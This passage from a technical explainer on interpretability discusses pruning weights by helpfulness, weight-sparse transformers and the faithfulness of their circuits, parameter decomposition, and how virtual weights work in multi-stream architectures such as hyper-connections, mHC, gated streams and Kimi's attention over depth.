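Turner, Wu and Batson then removed weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 45% raised the loss on new text by only 0.0001 nats. Removing 70% raised it by 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more at every level. When only 1% remained, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, performance was much worse.

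Even 15% of 331 million is about 50 million weights, far too many to read, and this model has only one layer. Better measures may not narrow them down much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness and 12.7% were never used. Random measurement error around zero would also make about half the results positive, but the share was still in the tens of percent when the researchers counted only weights whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

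A weight can be reliably helpful and still contribute very little. In the sample, 2.4% of weights accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness, which would be about 8 million weights in the whole model. Reaching 99% would take 13.6%, or 45 million. These estimates assume that the effects of removing weights add up, which they may not. The positive helpfulness values summed to about 13 times the negative ones, so interference reduces this model's accuracy only slightly, even though it makes the weights hard to interpret.

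The researchers suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. If the model groups tokens by language or part of speech, for example, a rule such as "an ending is followed by the beginning of a new word" might need only one connection between two groups, but thousands between individual tokens. Some of the transcoder's features were still polysemantic. Both measures of usefulness would be hard to apply to large models, except for weights that go directly to the logits.

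### Training a model with few weights

Researchers can also train a model to have few connections from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the stream. If one neuron writes to four of 2,048 coordinates and a later one reads from four, with both sets chosen at random, the chance that they share any is below 1%, and if they share none, the virtual weight between them is exactly zero.

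The OpenAI researchers tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it while the rest of the model was held at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. Two neurons in the first MLP layer detect the opening quotation mark and its type, and a later attention head attends to that token and copies the type to the final position.

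In another circuit, the model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete model did fail on long lists, which is good evidence that it uses this circuit.

The method takes a great deal of compute, and Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match the best ordinary ones. They have not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to understand. They also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps between the two streams, to help explain existing models, but those results are preliminary.

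### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

A small circuit that does a task is not necessarily the one the full model uses. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on English stories, and sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. But the search also found circuits for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 units were enough for an accuracy above 95% on this task, compared with about ten for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

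Some circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the model. In one model, a head that normally attends to the name in the sentence attended equally to all tokens in the circuit. In another test, the model had to predict the pronoun for the first of two people named in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, and many of the resulting circuits had learned to predict the gender opposite to the second person's. When both people had the same gender, these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, while the complete model gave it 0.81 on average.

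Normalisation can contribute to the problem. Removing most components makes the final stream vector shorter, so the last normalisation amplifies what remains, and a few weak contributions can then determine the answer. When Drori froze the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger, but some still gave wrong answers for two people of the same gender.

Drori blames the search for circuits, not the sparse training. The study also set removed activations to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that the averages used at OpenAI might have given more faithful ones. Its results therefore don't refute the circuit for quotation marks. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) avoids choosing a narrow task and tests whether individual weights in these models can be understood across all of their training data.

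### Learning which virtual weights to keep

*Sparsely-Connected Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Drori, 2025), by the same author, leaves the language model unchanged and makes the transcoder sparse. Training learns a mask that keeps or deletes each virtual weight, with a penalty for each one kept. The mask is the same for all texts. Unlike ERA, it can keep a useful negative weight even if that weight always silences its target.

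Drori tried this on the six-layer model Pythia-70M. Reconstruction improved with more connections per feature, and in a version with a median of about 100, many features and connections made sense. But many features were never active, and the memory needed for the masks grows with the square of the number of features. Drori doubted that the result was more informative than the largest virtual weights of an ordinary transcoder.

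Another obstacle is how finely the transcoder divides concepts into features. If it has learned separate features for elephants, lizards and cats, a later feature that responds to animals needs a connection from each of them. With a single "animal" feature, the later feature would need only one connection. As in the one-layer transformer, the number of necessary connections depends on the choice of units.

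### Decomposing parameters instead of activations

Transcoders imitate what a layer does, but they don't explain which of the model's own weights do it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* presents a method that splits the weights themselves. It writes each matrix as a sum of simple parts plus a small remainder,

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^\top ,$$

where part $c$ reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. Unlike a singular value decomposition, this sum can have more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

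The method is trained to find parts of which only a few matter on any given token. Removing any combination of the others must leave the output nearly unchanged, and the method searches for the most damaging combinations during training. This helps catch parts that cancel each other, which ordinary circuit searches can miss. If one part raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both changes nothing, so a search that only ever removes everything outside the circuit could discard them. Removing either one alone would show that it has an effect.

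The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The parts were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features and split less often into overly specific versions. Some parts in the attention layers describe computations that several heads share. To test their understanding, the researchers edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons.

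It is uncertain whether this method removes interference, because it assumes that a matrix is the sum of its mechanisms, and Olah and colleagues doubt that this is always true. In their example, two features that are never active together share one dimension, one as positive numbers and the other as negative, and the model has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, whereas adding a separate weight of 2 for each would give 4. One could call the shared weight a single mechanism here, but that is less natural when two operations share a weight only partly.

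The parts still communicate through the stream. The virtual weight from part $c$ of an early matrix to part $c'$ of a later one is $v_{c'}\cdot u_c$, and Turner, Wu and Batson expect interference among these weights too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition separates real connections from interference in a model where both are known. The toy model with 128 inputs and 16 dimensions would allow this test, because its designers chose the real connections.

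## Transformers with several residual streams or learned links between layers

The virtual weights described so far assume a single residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Some large language models from 2026 instead keep several streams in parallel, and others vary how much each layer takes from each earlier layer. The product $W_IW_O$ still appears in these models, but an extra factor, which usually depends on the text, scales it. In some of them, a message can also disappear from the stream even if no component cancels it.

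### Hyper-connections

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced the single stream with $n$ streams, usually four, each as wide as the original. All of them start as copies of the token's embedding. Counting attention and MLP layers separately, the input to layer $\ell$ is a weighted sum of the streams $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

$$z_\ell=\sum_s \alpha_{\ell,s}\,x_s .$$

If $f_\ell(z_\ell)$ is the layer's output, the model then updates each stream to

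$$x_s'=\sum_r M_{\ell,sr}\,x_r+\beta_{\ell,s}\,f_\ell(z_\ell).$$

The numbers $\alpha_{\ell,s}$ are read weights, the numbers $\beta_{\ell,s}$ are write weights, and $M_\ell$ is an $n\times n$ matrix that mixes the streams. After the last layer, the model adds up the streams and applies the unembedding. With one stream and all weights equal to 1, this is an ordinary transformer.

In the static version, training sets these weights once for all texts. They add only 768 parameters to a model with 1.2 billion. In the dynamic version, the model also computes part of each weight from the current contents of the streams. The ByteDance researchers trained both versions on 500 billion tokens. Validation loss was 2.811 for the ordinary model, 2.791 for the static version with four streams, and 2.781 for the dynamic version with four streams. A dynamic version with only one stream did slightly worse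 than the ordinary model, so the gain depends on having several streams.

### Why DeepSeek restricts the mixing matrix

A layer's output passes through every mixing matrix between it and any later layer that reads it. The product of many unrestricted matrices can become very large or very small. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, measured the product's size in a model with 27 billion parameters, using the largest absolute row or column sum. This sum peaked near 3,000, and the model's loss jumped around step 12,000 of training.

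The DeepSeek researchers therefore require each mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning it has no negative entries and every row and column sums to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old streams, plus the layer's output, and mixing leaves the sum of all streams unchanged. The product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so mixing can't amplify a signal at any depth. The researchers call this design manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC).

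To get a doubly stochastic matrix, the model makes all entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The result is only approximate, and the largest row or column sum for the 27B model was about 1.6 instead of 1. Yang and Gao (2026) avoid this error in *mHC-lite* by building each matrix as a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams.

With mHC, the 27B model's final loss was 0.021 lower than an ordinary model's, and training took 6.7% longer. The mHC model scored higher than the ordinary model on all eight benchmarks and higher than the model with unrestricted hyper-connections on seven. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the ordinary model scored 43.8, unrestricted hyper-connections 48.9 and mHC 51.0.

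The benefit of the mixing itself is less clear. In an early test by Xie and colleagues, learned mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and learned read and write weights lowered it by only another 0.005. But the test added mixing first, while all streams had equal read and write weights. Such streams stay identical without mixing, so mixing was the only thing that could make them differ. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) finds that learned read and write weights remain competitive with mHC even without mixing, and that the doubly stochastic restriction reduces the benefit of mixing.

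### Virtual weights with mixing matrices

Suppose layer $i$ writes $\Delta_i=W_Oa$. It adds $\beta_{i,s}\Delta_i$ to each stream $s$, so the vector $\beta_i$ lists the message's strength in each stream. Every later mixing matrix multiplies this list, and layer $\ell$ then combines its entries using its read weights. The message arrives with strength

$$m_{i\to\ell}=\alpha_\ell^\top\,M_{\ell-1}\cdots M_{i+1}\,\beta_i ,$$

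and the matrix of virtual weights is

$$m_{i\to\ell}\,W_IW_O .$$

*Attention Residuals* (2026), a report by the Kimi Team, derives the same factor. If one stacks all the streams into one long vector, the reader's and writer's full matrices enclose the mixing matrices:

$$(\alpha_\ell^\top\otimes W_I)\,(M_{\ell-1}\cdots M_{i+1}\otimes I)\,(\beta_i\otimes W_O)=m_{i\to\ell}\,W_IW_O .$$

The Kronecker product $\otimes$ combines a matrix that acts across the streams with one that acts inside each stream. The mixing matrices act the same way on every coordinate of a stream, so their effect on the virtual weights between two layers is to multiply them all by a single number. The relative sizes of those weights are therefore the same as without mixing, and components with orthogonal subspaces still have no direct connection. Mixing does change how the weights compare between different pairs of layers,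 because each pair has its own factor. As in ordinary models, normalisation also divides the reading component's input by a scale that depends on the text.

With unrestricted hyper-connections, $m_{i\to\ell}$ can be zero or negative. A zero value disconnects two layers even if they use the same directions, and a negative value makes an excitatory connection inhibitory. In mHC, all read weights, write weights and mixing entries are positive, so $m_{i\to\ell}$ can become very small but stays positive.

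In the static version, $m_{i\to\ell}$ is a fixed number, so one can still calculate virtual weights without running the model. In the dynamic version and in mHC, it varies by token, but one can record it on a given text and hold it constant, as with attention patterns. This splits the reader's input exactly into contributions from each writer. It doesn't predict the effect of removing a writer, because the removal could also change the later read, write and mixing weights.

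### How a message can fade without deletion

Take two streams with the same mixing matrix at every layer,

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{bmatrix}.$$

Suppose a component writes a message of strength 1 to the first of two streams. After one mixing step, the first stream holds 0.9 of the message and the second holds 0.1. After five steps, the strengths are 0.66 and 0.34, and after ten they are 0.55 and 0.45. A layer that reads only the second stream then receives almost as much of the message as one that reads only the first, even though no component wrote it there.

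A matrix that swaps the two streams would move the whole message in one step. Both matrices are doubly stochastic, so the message's strengths in the two streams always add up to 1. Mixing without this restriction can also shrink the total. If each step multiplies both streams by 0.9, about 35% of the message's strength remains after ten steps.

No component has written the negative of the message in any of these cases. In GELU-4L, a falling projection ratio meant that later components were removing a head's output. In a model with several streams, mixing could also lower the ratio, so one would have to rule that out first. Mixing affects direct logit attribution less if the model adds the streams with equal weights before the unembedding, because doubly stochastic mixing preserves their sum.

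Zhu and colleagues found a possible use for this freedom when they calculated how much each layer's output contributes to the input of every later layer in a model with 1 billion parameters. The token embedding contributed to most layers but was almost absent from the final output. An ordinary transformer always has the direct path $W_UW_E$, and later components can only offset it by writing the opposite to the residual stream. Zhu and colleagues' model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 does, so removing the embedding probably helps it avoid predicting the current token again.

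### What a large trained model does with four streams

*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, 43 layers and four streams. A typical attention or MLP layer reads from and writes to about two of the streams, but the dominant stream changes with depth. The streams hold different contents, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 after the first layer. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) had found that much smaller models tend to rely on one dominant stream, but this evidently isn't true of all models with several streams.

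Most of the mixing happens in the first half of the model. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the mixing matrices in layers 22 to 42 with the identity, perplexity rose by 1.9%. Doing the same in layers 0 to 21 raised it by 41%. When they instead fixed each early matrix at its average over many texts, perplexity rose by only 0.2%.

The model works almost as well when its early mixing matrices are the same for every text, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to compute its virtual weights. The original matrices may still vary from text to text, and so may the read and write weights. At a typical layer, about nine tokens in ten have the same dominant stream, but the researchers did not test also fixing the read and write weights at their averages.

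The late mixing matrices are close to the identity, but on average they still make each stream exchange about 1.8% of its contents at every attention or MLP layer. If the exchange is spread evenly over the streams, a message written at layer 22 keeps only about half its strength in its original stream by the end of the model. Replacing these matrices had little effect, so the model apparently doesn't depend much on which stream holds a message in the late layers.

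### Separate streams with a gate on each coordinate

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion parameters, has four streams and no mixing matrix. Each stream is therefore a plain sum of what is written to it, and a message stays there unless a component cancels it. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that mixing the streams brought no significant improvement once the reads and writes were flexible enough.

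The read is more complicated than in mHC. The model normalises each stream separately, multiplies every coordinate by its own gate, and averages the results. The gates depend on the text. The virtual weights become

$$W_I\,D_{i\to\ell}\,W_O ,$$

where $D_{i\to\ell}$ is a diagonal matrix that combines the write weights, the gates and the normalisation.

A diagonal matrix can change the pattern of virtual weights as well as their size. Suppose a neuron writes $(2,0,1)$ and a later one has the read direction $(1,0,-2)$. In an ordinary stream, the virtual weight is $2-2=0$. If the gates are $(1,1,0.5)$, it becomes $2-1=1$. Two components can therefore be directly connected even if one writes to a subspace orthogonal to the one the other reads from. The gates also act on individual coordinates, so rotating the streams would change what the model computes. This architecture therefore makes the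 coordinates special, whatever the optimiser does.

Because the streams in this design don't mix, the Qwen researchers could split each layer's input exactly into what each earlier component had written. They compared a 20-layer model of this design with an otherwise identical single-stream model. One stream mostly preserved what the first layer had written, while the other three mainly carried information between nearby layers. For example, the first layer's token-mixing output supplied 13.8% of the input to the attention layer at layer 15, compared with 2.0% in the single-stream model. In all five models they checked, exactly one stream had this long-range role.

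These percentages compare the lengths of contributions before the reading layer applies its matrix $W_I$. A large contribution could lie mostly in directions that have little or no effect on the layer, so the percentages measure how much is available to the layer, not how much it uses.

### Attention over depth

The Kimi Team's design, also called Attention Residuals, has no running sum of all earlier outputs. Each layer forms its input by attending to those outputs at the same position:

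$$z_\ell=\sum_{i<\ell}m_{i\to\ell}\,v_i,\qquad m_{i\to\ell}=\frac{\exp\!\big(q_\ell\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j<\ell}\exp\!\big(q_\ell\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)} .$$

Here $v_0$ is the token embedding, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and $q_\ell$ is a learned vector that is the same for every text. Training starts with $q_\ell=0$, which gives all earlier outputs equal weight. The layer's input is then the ordinary residual stream divided by the number of terms, and the layer's normalisation removes almost all of the effect of this division.

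The virtual weights are again $m_{i\to\ell}W_IW_O$, but the factor $m_{i\to\ell}$ now depends on the outputs of all earlier layers. Suppose a layer gives three earlier outputs the scores 2, 0 and 0, so that the first has a weight of 0.79. If the second score is 2 on another text, the weight of the first falls to 0.47, which weakens the link between the two layers even if the first output itself is unchanged.

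Later layers can still read an earlier output even if the layers before them gave it little weight, because each layer calculates its own weights from the stored outputs. But with mixing matrices, later layers receive only what remains after earlier mixing.

The link is a fixed weight only if $m_{i\to\ell}$ doesn't depend on the text. The Kimi Team tested a fixed version by replacing the attention scores with learned constants. In a 16-layer model, the loss was 1.766 with an ordinary stream, 1.749 with constants and 1.737 with attention. Fixed links therefore kept more than half of the gain, although DenseFormer, an older design with fixed links, brought no gain in the same test.

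Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory in large models, so the practical version adds up the outputs within blocks of layers and attends to the sums. The Kimi Team used it in a model with 48 billion parameters and 54 layers, divided into nine blocks of six. Each layer attends to at most ten sources, and all layer outputs in a finished block are scaled by the same factor. Within a block, outputs accumulate as in an ordinary residual stream. The model matched or beat an ordinary one on all 15 benchmarks, and scored 44.4 rather than 36.9 on difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond). Layer outputs also stopped growing steadily with depth, because the sum starts again at each block.

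The Kimi Team found that in 16-layer models, each layer gives the most weight to the layer just before it and some to the embedding and a few distant layers.

### Released models and the missing circuit analysis

By late 2026, these designs had moved well beyond research prototypes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes mHC as part of the whole V4 series. Zhao and colleagues list Tencent's Hy4-preview as a model with four streams and no mixing. Kimi announced that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses attention over depth. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) dates the model's open-weight release to 27 July.

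| Model | Design | Extra factor in the virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 series | Four streams with restricted mixing | One number, which includes the mixing product |
| Hy4-preview | Four streams without mixing | One number, from read and write weights alone |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Four streams with gated reads | One number for each coordinate |
| Kimi K3 | Attention over depth | One softmax weight |

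Nobody appears to have traced a circuit of individual heads or neurons in any of these models, though such a study may exist. Existing work analyzes whole streams or layers. For example, *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) removes and restores entire streams in a small mHC model to test whether they hold the same information. It notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream.

The attention layers also make these models harder to analyse. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, three of every four attention layers use a recurrent method that compresses earlier positions into a memory of fixed size, and Kimi K3 uses a related method. A fixed QK matrix alone doesn't determine how such a layer weighs earlier positions, so analysing its circuits would require new methods even if the model had an ordinary residual stream.
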